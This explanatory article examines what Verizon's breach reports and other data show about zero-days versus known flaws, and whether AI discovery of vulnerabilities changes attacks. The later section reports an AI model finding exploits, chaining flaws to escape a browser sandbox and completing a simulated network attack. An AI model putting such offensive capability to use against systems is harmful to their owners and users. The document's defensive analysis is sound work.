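# Do known weaknesses, rather than zero-days, drive most cyber intrusions? The argument from breach data

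## How does the Data Breach Investigations Report classify a breach?

Many security practitioners think that most intrusions depend on stolen passwords, deception, misconfigured systems or software flaws that already have a patch. Some of them conclude that AI that can find unknown flaws adds little to what attackers can do. Their main evidence is the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), an annual study of security incidents by the US telecommunications company Verizon.

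*Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* is typical of the practical half of this view. In it, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that supplies data to the DBIR, argues that basic practices remain the most effective defence. Whether the DBIR also supports the conclusion about AI depends partly on what Verizon counts and how.

### Flaws, patches and catalogs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. A known vulnerability, or n-day, has been publicly disclosed and normally has a patch, though many organisations have not yet applied it. A zero-day becomes an n-day once the vendor releases a patch, but attackers can still exploit it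 on systems where the patch has not been installed.

Disclosed vulnerabilities normally get a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. The catalog had 1,526 entries in February 2026, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

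The word "known" in the KEV catalog's name means that CISA knows a flaw has been exploited. A flaw can qualify whether the attacks began before the patch or years after it, so the catalog includes zero-days as well as n-days. CISA added fifteen zero-days in May 2025 alone.

### How Verizon builds the dataset

The 2026 edition, the nineteenth, came out in May 2026 and covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Its introduction mistakenly gives the period as "Oct 2024 through Nov 2025". The edition's note on the dataset gives the right dates, as do Verizon's web page for the report and press accounts such as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon analysed more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 breaches, in 145 countries.

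Almost a hundred organisations send Verizon anonymised data. They include large incident-response companies, small forensics firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly known incidents. It combines all this using VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which it developed in 2010 to put everyone's data into one format, as Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe* explains.

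Some partners write VERIS records themselves, while others send data in their own format for Verizon to convert. Hand-coding is now uncommon, and Verizon notes in a footnote that most sharing is machine to machine. Software then checks each record against the vocabulary's rules, running nightly for about two months.

A VERIS record has four parts. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* puts them as plain questions:

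- Actor: whose actions affected the assets?
- Action: what actions affected them?
- Asset: which assets were affected?
- Attribute: how were they affected?

The possible attributes are confidentiality (somebody saw or took data), integrity (somebody altered something) and availability (something stopped working). A record can hold several values for each part.

Actions fall into seven categories:

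- Hacking: getting past technical security controls.
- Malware: running malicious software on a device.
- Social: deceiving or pressuring people.
- Misuse: an insider's abuse of access that the organisation granted.
- Physical: theft, tampering or force.
- Error: mistakes and omissions.
- Environmental: floods, power failures and the like.

Each category divides into varieties. Phishing, for example, is a variety of Social. VERIS also has a field called "vector" for the channel an action used, such as email or a VPN (a remote-access connection into a company's network). The DBIR uses "initial access vector" differently, to mean the first means of entry that investigators can determine for a breach. Most of these are varieties of action.

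The DBIR also separates incidents from breaches. An incident compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which data was confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party, not just potentially exposed. In the 2026 edition, floods of traffic that knock websites offline accounted for 5,514 incidents but only 3 breaches.

Whether a lost or stolen device counts as a breach depends heavily on the word "confirmed". Verizon counted 82% of these incidents as breaches in the 2025 edition and 17% in the 2026 edition. It suggests that victims often could not tell whether anyone had opened the data. Other bodies use different definitions. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview*, for example, counts information that is simply lost as a data breach.

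### One ransomware attack, coded

In a hypothetical breach, a caller posing as the IT help desk persuades an employee to reveal a password. The attacker uses it to log in to the company's VPN, exploits an unpatched file server, copies the files and encrypts the originals for ransom.

| Step | Action category | Variety | Counts as initial access vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call obtains the password | Social | Pretexting | Yes |
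| Attacker logs in | Hacking | Use of stolen credentials | No |
| Attacker exploits the server | Hacking | Exploitation of a vulnerability | No |
| Attacker encrypts the files | Malware | Ransomware | No |

The copying makes this a breach. Encryption by itself harms availability, so without confirmed disclosure the case would stay an incident, even if it ruined the company.

In the tally of action categories, the breach counts once under Social, once under Malware and once under Hacking, even though it involved two hacking steps. A dataset containing only this breach would show 100% for each of the three categories, or 300% in total. Likewise, in the full dataset for the 2026 edition, Hacking appears in 64% of breaches, Malware in 63% and Social in 21%, which adds up to 148% before counting the other four categories. Because one breach can count in several categories, the action percentages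 can't be read as shares of a whole.

The breach counts once in the tally of initial access vectors, as pretexting. The tally does not show that the attacker used a stolen password or that the company had left a server unpatched. If the employee had never mentioned the phone call, the login would be the earliest step anyone could identify, and the attack would count as credential abuse (entry or movement through stolen, guessed or reused login details).

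The records are generally weak on the order of events. *Unbroken chains* (2019), a chapter of that year's report, says that Verizon had only recently changed VERIS to hold chains of events, and that some records lacked the detail to trace an attacker's path. Verizon's public code page for VERIS lists sequencing of all four parts among the features being considered for a later version.

Credential abuse ranks differently depending on whether one counts only the first vector or any stage of the attack. In the 2026 edition, it is the first vector in 13% of breaches, well behind exploited vulnerabilities, which have risen to first place at 31%. But Verizon finds credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, the highest figure for any stage. Exploitation changes little, from 31% as first vector to 32% in the list of action varieties at any stage, which has a slightly different base. In these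 records, an exploited flaw is therefore nearly always the way in, while attackers more often use login details once they are already inside. Someone could correctly quote the same edition to argue either that passwords matter most or that software flaws do.

### What the initial-access chart omits

Verizon draws the chart only from "non-Error, non-Misuse" breaches, about 20,000 of the 22,600. The exclusion is understandable, since a clerk who mails a file to the wrong address has not broken in. But it also removes most misconfiguration, one of the four routes in the practitioners' argument, because VERIS codes it as an Error. In these cases, somebody puts a data store on the internet without access controls, and a security researcher usually finds it. Misconfiguration was among the three most common mistakes in the 1,750 breaches of the Miscellaneous Errors pattern.

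Some misconfiguration appears in the chart under another category. Verizon traces many of the year's publicised cloud breaches to missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) or to access keys that nobody had replaced. Such breaches would ordinarily count as credential abuse, so the chart can neither confirm nor refute a claim about misconfiguration as a whole.

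Its second gap, which matters more for the argument about AI, is that zero-days and n-days share one category, exploitation of vulnerabilities. The law firm Mintz tells executives in its *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) that the leading vector is the exploitation of "known" software vulnerabilities. Nothing in the chart shows that the vulnerabilities were known. The chart's title, "Known initial access vectors", uses the word to describe the vectors.

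The four vectors that Verizon reports are exploitation (31%), phishing (16%), credential abuse (13%) and pretexting (6%). Together they account for 66% of breaches, so about a third fall under none of them.

### How recoding moves the numbers

Verizon added pretexting to that list of tracked vectors in 2026. In Verizon's usage, phishing is asynchronous, meaning the attacker sends a message and waits for the victim to act on it. In pretexting, the attacker uses an invented story to manipulate the victim in a live conversation, by phone or chat. Verizon added it because several prominent ransomware cases had started that way, and because training people to spot malicious emails does little to protect help desk staff who are inclined to help whoever contacts them.

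The new category includes some breaches that would previously have counted as credential abuse, since a successful pretext often ends in a stolen password. Credential abuse fell from 22% in the 2025 edition to 13%, but Verizon reports that it would have been 16% under the old list. The new category therefore accounts for three points of the nine-point drop, and the other six may well include a real decline.

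Phishing and pretexting are also harder to separate than percentages suggest. The VERIS wording reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *action.social.variety.Phishing* covers "any type of *ishing" and says that phishing usually contains some pretexting. Voice phishing, or vishing, seems from its name to belong in that category, but Verizon codes it as pretexting in the 2026 edition.

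Earlier editions have similar breaks. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) stopped counting malicious insiders in its "human element" figure, which was 68% and would have been 76% under the old definition. The same edition found Errors in 28% of breaches. Verizon attributed this to several new contributors that receive legally mandatory breach notifications, which include mistakes that don't lead anyone to call an incident-response firm. The related pattern, Miscellaneous Errors, fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% and 8% in the next two. That drop doesn't establish that workers made fewer mistakes, because the percentage also depends on which organizations contribute data.

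### What kind of sample this is

The methodology appendix describes the data as a convenience sample, meaning whatever contributors happen to have, and the work as exploratory. Verizon's analysts look for patterns and do not test causal hypotheses. They do not claim that the findings represent all breaches in all organisations.

In another appendix, Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk specialist, sets out the conditions a breach must meet to appear in the report. The attack had to succeed, somebody had to notice it, it had to be available to a contributor, and it had to pass a quality filter. The filter requires at least one known action category and, except for confirmed breaches, at least seven coded details across 34 fields. The report therefore omits attacks that were stopped or never found. Martin-Vegue's example is ransomware, which was present in 48% of the breaches. That figure is ransomware's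 share of the breaches that met these conditions, not an organisation's chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

Verizon notes that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the data and classified ones less likely. Gangs that post their victims' names online are therefore easier to count than spies who leave quietly. If spies favour different methods from extortionists, the data will under-represent the spies' methods.

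Verizon treats details recorded as "unknown" as unmeasured and drops them from the sample size. This is standard, and it is harmless if the breaches with an unknown feature resemble the rest, but they may not. An intruder's login with a valid password can look like normal activity, whereas a widely publicised exploit tends to leave traces that investigators know to look for. Entries marked "Other" stay in the count. "Other" is the second-largest entry in the list of action varieties, and Verizon says it covers hacking and malware that it knows took place but could not classify.

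Verizon also states a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points either way for breaches, which covers only random sampling error. For a share *p* among *n* independent records, the usual 95% margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so it shrinks as records accumulate, wherever they come from. To use invented numbers, if 20% of 10,000 breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, the margin would be about 0.8 points. If a few large extortion campaigns added 5,000 breaches, and 60% of them began that way, the combined share would rise to 33% and the margin would narrow slightly, even if attackers had not changed their methods.

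Something like this may have happened in 2026. Verizon says it recruited contributors and also "doubled down" on collecting data in bulk from major public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. The number of breaches in the report has more than doubled since the 2024 edition, which had 10,626. Such data was plentiful, as the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,835 posts on extortionists' leak sites in 2025, up from 6,034 the year before.

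These records often lack detail, and some may be false. Verizon does not know the victim's size in 15,006 of its 22,625 breaches. It often codes the data stolen in ransomware cases as "Internal" because nobody can say exactly what the attackers took. It also warns that gangs recycle old breaches, repost their partners' breaches and invent others to look more successful.

Breaches in the same campaign are also not independent. In 2025, a single gang used one zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, to claim more than 100 victims. A count of breaches would include over 100 cases of exploitation, even though they resulted from something closer to one decision by the attackers.

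The bias may not all be towards exploitation. Another of the year's big campaigns used stolen access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on to the customer database Salesforce, and its victims would raise the count for credential abuse. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because samples are so plentiful. It reported the pretexting result both ways, 13% and 16%, but gives no such comparison beside the initial-access chart for the records it gathered in bulk, so the size of their effect on the 31% is unknown.

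## How do attackers get in, and how often is the flaw already known?

In the 2025 DBIR, credential abuse was still the most common way for attackers to first get into an organisation, narrowly ahead of exploited vulnerabilities. A year later, exploitation was more than twice as common as credential abuse as the first way in.

| Share of breaches | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | 20% | 31% |
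| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% |
| Pretexting | Not tracked | 6% |
| Miscellaneous Errors pattern | 12% | 8% |

The first four rows leave out breaches that Verizon codes as Error or Misuse, while the last row is a share of all breaches. Miscellaneous Errors were at 25% in the 2024 edition, and exploitation has kept growing since then. The new pretexting category explains some of the fall in credential abuse, but not enough to change which vector leads.

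There is still a large trade in stolen logins. Initial access brokers get into organisations and sell the access to others, including ransomware gangs. VPN access made up 44% of the offers Verizon sampled. An ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. Some of this access originally came from software flaws, including ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Brokers were selling access through these flaws mostly two to three years after they were disclosed.

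Verizon also checked whether ransomware victims' login details had leaked beforehand. For 27% of victims, it found no leak within the year. Among the rest, half had a leak in the 95 days before the gang named them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that attackers got in with leaked passwords, because leaks are common. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven a year, or nearly two every 95 days, whether or not anyone attacked them.

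### Two claims that need different evidence

People who cite the DBIR often merge the claim that most intrusions need no zero-day with the claim that most exploited flaws were already known.

The 2026 edition supports the claim that most intrusions need no zero-day. Even if every exploited flaw in the data had been a zero-day, attackers would have used zero-days to get in for only 31% of the breaches in the initial-access chart. Counting exploitation at any stage of the attack barely raises that maximum. The sampling problems apply here too, and the maximum is up from 20% a year earlier, but it is still well below half.

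The same 31% can't show that most exploited flaws were already known, because it combines known flaws and zero-days. In its commentary, Verizon gives more attention to known flaws. It links the rise in exploitation to "unpatched or otherwise exposed systems" and mentions several large cases in which organisations or their partners had left software unpatched, but it doesn't say what share of the 31% these cases make up.

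An older DBIR finding has a similar limit. Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2015) repeats the 2008 first edition's conclusion that the patch had been out for months in the overwhelming majority of attacks on known vulnerabilities, and for more than a year in 71%. This is a good argument for patching, but it covers only attacks on known vulnerabilities, so it can't show how many attackers used unknown ones.

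### How long known flaws stay open

The DBIR has much better evidence on how slowly organisations fix known flaws. For the 2026 edition, Verizon combined vulnerability scans from more than 13,000 organisations and looked for flaws of any age that were in the KEV catalog by the end of 2025. It then checked whether each organisation had patched every affected system.

Organisations had fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They had left 16% entirely unpatched and had patched the rest on only some of their systems. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Workload is probably part of the reason, as the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to fix, up from 11.

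Verizon also followed individual detections over four years, using more than a billion records from Qualys, a security company and research partner. One flaw on 500 machines counts as 500 detections. After four weeks, 35% of the 2025 detections were still open, compared with 27% in 2024. After one week, between 60% and 70% were still open in every year, regardless of volume or how mature the organisation was. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the fastest that organisations can patch in practice.

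Detections rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations stayed roughly the same. Organisations patched far more in 2025 than in earlier years but still fell behind. They fixed 12% of detections before CISA added the flaw to its catalog, down from 17%, although the number fixed that early rose by 30%.

The scans show that attackers have plenty of known flaws to choose from, but not which ones they used, because scans measure exposure rather than break-ins.

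Verizon also uses data on exploitation activity from another partner, Empirical Security, which gives a closer view of attackers' behaviour. Of the catalog's 1,526 flaws, 991 had some detected activity in the twelve months to February 2026. Nearly half of those were under attack on an average of 96% of days. And 80% of this group had entered the CVE database before 2024, so organisations had had about two years to patch them.

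Age alone is a poor guide to which old flaws are dangerous. Verizon modelled about 1.4 million daily observations over six years to estimate how likely attackers were to newly exploit a flaw within 30 days. The probability roughly halved after 30 days without exploitation, again after 90 days, and again after about nine months. After about a year without exploitation, attackers were no more likely to exploit a flaw than one that nobody had ever exploited.

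Attack activity also differs from successful breaches. A bot can try an old exploit against millions of addresses every day without finding a vulnerable system, and sensors will still record the attacks. A gang that uses a new flaw over one weekend may barely appear in the sensor records and still steal data from a hundred companies.

### The dispute over the 2015 and 2016 exploit data

The DBIR has had this problem before. Its 2015 edition stated that 99.9% of exploited vulnerabilities "had been compromised more than a year after the associated CVE was published", which is about the strongest version of the known-flaws claim anyone has made.

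The figure came from Risk I/O, a company that sold vulnerability management software, not from breach records. Risk I/O searched security logs from more than 20,000 enterprises for the signatures of known exploits, then matched the hits with vulnerability scans of the same networks. It counted over 200 million "successful exploitations" this way.

The method could hardly have found a zero-day, because it needed a signature for the exploit and a scanner test for the flaw, and those normally exist only once somebody has identified the flaw. Verizon acknowledged a lag between the first attacks and the ability to detect them.

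The 99.9% also seems to be a share of events, not of distinct flaws. Ten flaws accounted for almost 97% of the exploitation, and Verizon described the remainder as "7 million other exploited vulnerabilities", although the dataset had only hundreds of distinct flaws. A few noisy signatures for old flaws could therefore determine the result.

On the next page, the same edition said that about half of the CVEs exploited in 2014 were attacked within a month of publication. That probably refers only to flaws published that year, since another chart in the section puts just 24 of 792 exploited flaws in the under-a-month group. Still, a reader could conclude from the same few pages either that almost all exploited flaws are old or that half are attacked within a month.

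In *some potential problems extrapolating from data in security*, raesene (2015) soon questioned the data, pointing out that eight of the ten most exploited flaws dated from 2002 or before, which seemed like too many even if organizations were slow to patch.

Kenna Security, formerly Risk I/O, supplied the data again in 2016. According to Tenable's *Verizon’s 2016 DBIR Report*, ten known flaws this time accounted for 85% of successful exploits, and more than 900 others made up the rest. Jericho (2016), who had raised problems with the previous year's list, was among the first to question the new one, on the blog of the vulnerability database OSVDB.

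The most detailed critique was *The DBIR's 'Forest' of Exploit Signatures* (2016), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits. It focused on one entry in the top ten, a weakness in encrypted web connections called FREAK. To use FREAK, an attacker has to sit between a vulnerable client and a vulnerable server, weaken the encryption, and then break a 512-bit key at a cost of about $75 per session. The attacker can then read that session but gets no access to either machine, so hardly anyone would choose FREAK over the easier options.

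Kenna said it counted an exploitation as successful when a scanner had found the flaw, an intrusion detection system had raised an alert for it, and there was some further sign of compromise. Trail of Bits replied that both tools produce many false alarms, and that harmless research scans could trigger the same alerts. Rory McCune found that Kenna's spike in FREAK "exploitation" occurred while University of Michigan researchers were scanning the internet for the flaw. Rob Graham noted that typical FREAK signatures detect when a client offers weak encryption, not when an attack occurs.

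Trail of Bits also argued that the method missed many real attacks. Flaws in browsers, Flash and Office documents were prominent in other records of intrusions, but network sensors and scanners rarely detected their exploitation. Kenna's chief executive later admitted that the company had not checked the analysis against its own product. Verizon published its own admission, and the 2017 edition had no Kenna chapter.

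The 31% in the 2026 edition comes from breach records, so none of this undermines it. It is more relevant to the 2026 activity data, though the problem is milder there because Verizon limited that analysis to the KEV catalog, where a flaw as impractical to exploit as FREAK would be unlikely to appear. But the number of days on which sensors detect activity can still depend more on bots than on break-ins.

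### How many exploited flaws were zero-days?

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 90 zero-days exploited by attackers in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google counts a flaw as an exploited zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available.

Attackers never use the great majority of CVEs, so the 90 zero-days should be compared with the number of newly exploited flaws, not with the more than 48,000 CVEs published in 2025. The security company VulnCheck found 884 flaws that were first known to be exploited in 2025. If the two companies' counts were comparable, about one newly exploited flaw in ten would be a zero-day.

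VulnCheck's data point to a higher share. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had exploited 28.96% of the 884 flaws on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6% the year before. That is about 256 flaws, nearly three times Google's figure. The share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. VulnCheck uses the CVE date as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. Garrity warns that not all the flaws in VulnCheck's 29% are zero-days, and told Infosecurity Magazine for *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some had already appeared in public advisories. VulnCheck also covers a very wide range of products, including cameras and WordPress software, and it published the CVEs for 81 of the 884 flaws itself.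 If a vendor patches a flaw on Monday, attackers exploit it on Tuesday and the CVE appears on Wednesday, VulnCheck includes the flaw in its 29%, but it is not a zero-day by Google's definition.

Both counts can also be too low, because they depend on somebody noticing the attack. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN appliances, but they think the real number is higher because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers.

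On these figures, most newly exploited flaws were already public when attackers were first seen using them. In 2025, zero-days made up a larger share of the flaws used by ransomware groups. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) identified 39 flaws disclosed in 2025 that ransomware groups had used by the end of the year. Defenders discovered 56.4% of these flaws because financially motivated attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. In 2024, the share was 33% of 52 flaws.

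I would not lean heavily on the 56.4%.

It amounts to 22 flaws, and Condon and colleagues point out that a few clusters of related flaws can move a percentage based on so few cases. Evidence linking a flaw to ransomware also tends to arrive months late. Google, using its own attribution, tied only nine zero-days in 2025 to financially motivated groups, and two of those were used in attacks that ended in ransomware. The 39 include only flaws disclosed that year, which leaves out the older flaws that gangs still use.

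CISA's *2023 Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2024) is the easiest list for both sides to cite. CISA wrote it with other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and it names 15 flaws. NSA (2024), the US signals-intelligence agency and a co-author, says 11 of them were first exploited as zero-days, compared with two in the 2022 list. In the same announcement, its cybersecurity technical director notes that all 15 are now publicly known.

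NSA defines a zero-day differently again, as a flaw unknown to the system's owner, the developer and the general public. If a researcher privately reports a flaw to the vendor and attackers exploit it before the patch is ready, it is a zero-day under Google's definition but not under NSA's.

### Flaws, attacks and victims

Even with one agreed definition, the answer depends on whether we count flaws, breaches or attempts. In an invented example, attackers use four flaws in a year. Flaw A starts as a zero-day and leads to 60 breaches before the patch and 20 after it. Flaws B, C and D are old and lead to 10 breaches each. Sensors record 1,000 attempts to exploit A and a million for each of the others.

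| Unit | Zero-day share |
|---|---|
| Flaws that began as zero-days | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Breaches before a patch existed | 60 of 110 (55%) |
| Breaches through a flaw that began as a zero-day | 80 of 110 (73%) |
| Attempts on a flaw that began as a zero-day | 1,000 of 3,001,000 (0.03%) |

Real flaws vary at least this much. In 2023 the extortion group Cl0p used a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, in a campaign that affected an estimated 2,700 or more organisations. That flaw is one of the 15 on the Five Eyes list. The 90 zero-days Google counted for 2025 include many in phones and other consumer products. Companies that sell spyware to governments account for more of the attributed cases than traditional state espionage groups do. A zero-day used against a handful of phones counts as much in Google's total as one used to break into hundreds of corporate networks.

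The same flaw can also be a zero-day for its first victims and a known flaw for later ones. Attackers were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite by 9 August 2025, weeks before there was a patch. Patching faster would not have helped the companies they hit that month, but it could have helped those they reached after the patch came out. A Fortinet flaw that began as a zero-day had links to six named ransomware families by the end of 2025, the most of any flaw disclosed that year.

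The Five Eyes agencies found that attackers have most success with a flaw in the first two years after its disclosure, and less later as organisations patch or replace their systems. A "known" flaw can be one that an organisation has neglected for years or one that it has only just learned of. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, became public in early December 2025 with a fix already available. By 31 December there were 236 working public exploits for it. An organisation that took 43 days to patch, the median for KEV flaws, would still have been exposed on that date.

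## Does it follow that AI discovery of zero-days adds little?

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers did not know about. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that maintainers had so far fully patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found.

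Anthropic calls any previously undiscovered flaw a zero-day, whether or not an attacker has used it, so its count of thousands isn't comparable to Google's count of 90 exploited zero-days for 2025.

### What practitioners answered

Many security practitioners judged AI discovery of zero-days from their experience of breaches. Some said that it changes little. Others said only that it isn't most organisations' first problem, a claim that is much easier to defend.

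The boldest answer, Grossman's (2026) *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn’t Change a Thing*, appeared on the day of the announcement. Grossman argues that a larger supply of flaws makes no difference, because attackers have only ever exploited 1–2% of known CVEs (a figure from incident-response firms) and could already use far more. Grossman allows that state-backed attackers might use AI to exploit more of them, but thinks relatively few organisations need to worry about those attackers.

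*Mythos Zero Days Aren't the Real Problem*, from the newsletter Basics Are Hard, comes close to this position and blames network design for most serious intrusions. *A Reasoned Take On Mythos For Security Leaders* (Hamiel, 2026) is more moderate. One of its headings is "Attackers Don't Need 0-Days", but Hamiel, who works for Kudelski Security, expects some increase in exploitation and tells companies to patch faster.

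The weaker claim has more supporters. Elze (2026), of the consultancy TrustedSec, lists stolen credentials, phishing, exposed devices and known flaws as bigger problems for most organisations in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*. Elze is just as critical of people who dismiss Mythos, because faster exploit development makes every delay in patching riskier. In a sponsored post for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, the training company QA similarly says that most breaches require nothing like Mythos, but calls the model's ability to link several weaknesses into one attack a real step change.

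The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), the SANS Institute and the OWASP GenAI Security Project also published an emergency briefing. According to the SANS Institute (2026), more than 60 contributors wrote it in a weekend and more than 250 security chiefs reviewed it. The three groups urged organisations to act quickly but conceded that the collapse in the time attackers need to exploit a flaw "has not yet produced a proportional increase in the impact of exploitation". In *AI finds the bugs. Humans still have to fix everything else*, Stryker used this concession, which appears in an appendix, to argue that companies should worry more about their staff than about zero-days.

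Most of these people sell something close to what they recommend. Grossman's company, Root Evidence, aims to help customers eliminate the few flaws that attackers use. Stryker, who concludes that "People are the patch", works for Fable Security, whose business is employees' security behaviour. Gadi Evron, who led the briefing, runs Knostic, whose page *The AI Vulnerability Storm* presents the paper and also promotes the company's products. Anthropic also has a product to sell. All of them may be right, but their agreement or disagreement is weak evidence without the reasoning behind it.

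### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the case for "adds little" is roughly this:

1. Most intrusions need no new flaw.
2. Attackers take the cheapest route that works.
3. Cheap routes remain plentiful.
4. So cheaper zero-days would change little.

Elze's claim about priorities depends only on the first and third steps, which the breach and patching data support. Grossman's claim depends on all the steps remaining true after zero-days have become easier to find. The DBIR can't show that, because its data end in October 2025.

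### Past shares and past prices

The first two steps are in tension. If attackers choose routes by cost, the share of past intrusions that used zero-days partly reflects what zero-days cost at the time, and that share could change if zero-days became cheaper.

Atkinson makes this objection most fully in *Security Stagflation*. He is the chief information security officer of CIS, the non-profit that reads the DBIR as a case for basic security hygiene. He argues that every historical dataset on losses and vulnerabilities comes from a time when finding flaws took scarce expertise, and that the old base rates no longer hold now that anyone can find more flaws by spending more money.

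Elze's history of the field gives examples of attackers responding to prices. Criminals could once cheaply rent exploit kits such as Blackhole, which broke into computers through flaws in browsers and their plug-ins. When software makers removed Java and Flash from browsers and made Windows harder to exploit, attackers moved to malicious Office macros and scripts. Thieves who stole card numbers from shop tills lost much of their income once chip cards and better encryption arrived. Elze tells this history to show that defenders eventually adapt. It also shows that data on how often attackers use each method can go out of date within a few years.

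It is less clear how far the price of finding zero-days has fallen. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen bugs. The worst was 27 years old and lets a remote attacker crash the machine. They also found several flaws in the video library FFmpeg for about $10,000. Hamiel points out that neither result lets an attacker take control of a computer, and compares the search to a slot machine because nobody knows beforehand whether a program contains a valuable flaw. AI companies may also raise their prices.

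This is a fair criticism of those two bugs, but Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that gave an attacker without a login full control of a FreeBSD file server. Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities in a later Google analysis allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine.

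The cost per victim matters more than the cost per flaw. A stolen login opens one company and costs about $700 from a broker. Suppose a working zero-day costs $50,000 to produce. That is too much to spend on attacking one company whose password has leaked, but if the same exploit works on 100 companies, it costs $500 for each. This leaves out the cost of finding the victims, stealing the data and collecting the money, which is much of the cost of a campaign. Still, it suggests that a zero-day in a widely used product can already compete with stolen logins, and a lower price would make it competitive for smaller campaigns.

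Grossman replies that attackers ignore about 98% of the flaws they already have. This is good evidence that most additional flaws won't matter, but weaker evidence about the ones most useful to attackers. Many of the ignored flaws are hard to reach, unreliable or useless for getting into a network. Attackers who ignore those may still want another way into a popular firewall. Elze more usefully defines the flaws that matter as those an attacker can reach without spending more than they are willing to. AI could speed up the search for such flaws.

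### Targets without a cheap route

The second step depends on the words "that works". A bank or defence ministry may have strong authentication, well-trained help desks and fast patching, so the easy routes that work elsewhere fail there. The attacker then has to find a zero-day, bribe someone or give up. Making zero-days easier to obtain could let an attack on such a target succeed where it would otherwise fail, though it would hardly affect a company with an old, unpatched VPN.

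Hamiel and Grossman both make exceptions for attackers who can afford this. Hamiel's list of well-funded adversaries includes ransomware operators as well as states. That makes the exception rather large, because ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's DBIR and state-affiliated groups in close to 15%. Neither figure shows how many of those attacks needed a zero-day, and Verizon's bulk collection of espionage campaigns may have raised the state-affiliated figure.

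The best reply is that companies can design their networks to limit the damage from a flaw, even one that nobody has found yet and so can't be patched. Attackers have repeatedly exploited Fortigate firewalls, for example. According to the newsletter, the trouble is that companies put these trusted devices on the public internet and let them reach almost everything inside the network. Someone who takes over the firewall then has an easy path to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts across a Windows network. If the company limited what the firewall could reach, the next flaw would do less damage.

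But containment also relies on software. Mythos Preview linked four flaws to escape a browser and the operating system's restrictions on it. It also found ways for an ordinary user to gain administrator-level control on Linux. It found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The flaw lets one machine corrupt its host's memory, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit. According to ISACA's sponsored post, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, though the simulation had no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms.

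Containment also does little when the exposed system itself holds the valuable data. In the MOVEit campaign, the extortionists wanted the files on the file-transfer servers, so they didn't need to go further into the network. The newsletter's main criticism is also that companies mostly haven't built the kind of network it recommends.

### Can attackers use more flaws?

Everyone in this dispute accepts that attackers have many easy ways into systems. If they already have more openings than they can use, the limit may be their own time, and they would leave most additional flaws unused.

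Verizon's DBIR uses a similar idea to explain why attackers seldom return to flaws they have stopped using. Attackers have to develop exploits and maintain scanning infrastructure, and can do only so much of this at once. The DBIR concedes that automated discovery and exploit development "could upend" this assumption. If AI finds flaws and also does the work of exploiting them, attackers can exploit more of them at once.

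Early figures from VulnCheck support the capacity reply. The Next Web reported that published CVEs rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while known exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, hardly more than the 196 and 194 recorded for 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck also identified 1,061 flaws whose discovery was credited to AI. According to CyberScoop (2026), attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws.

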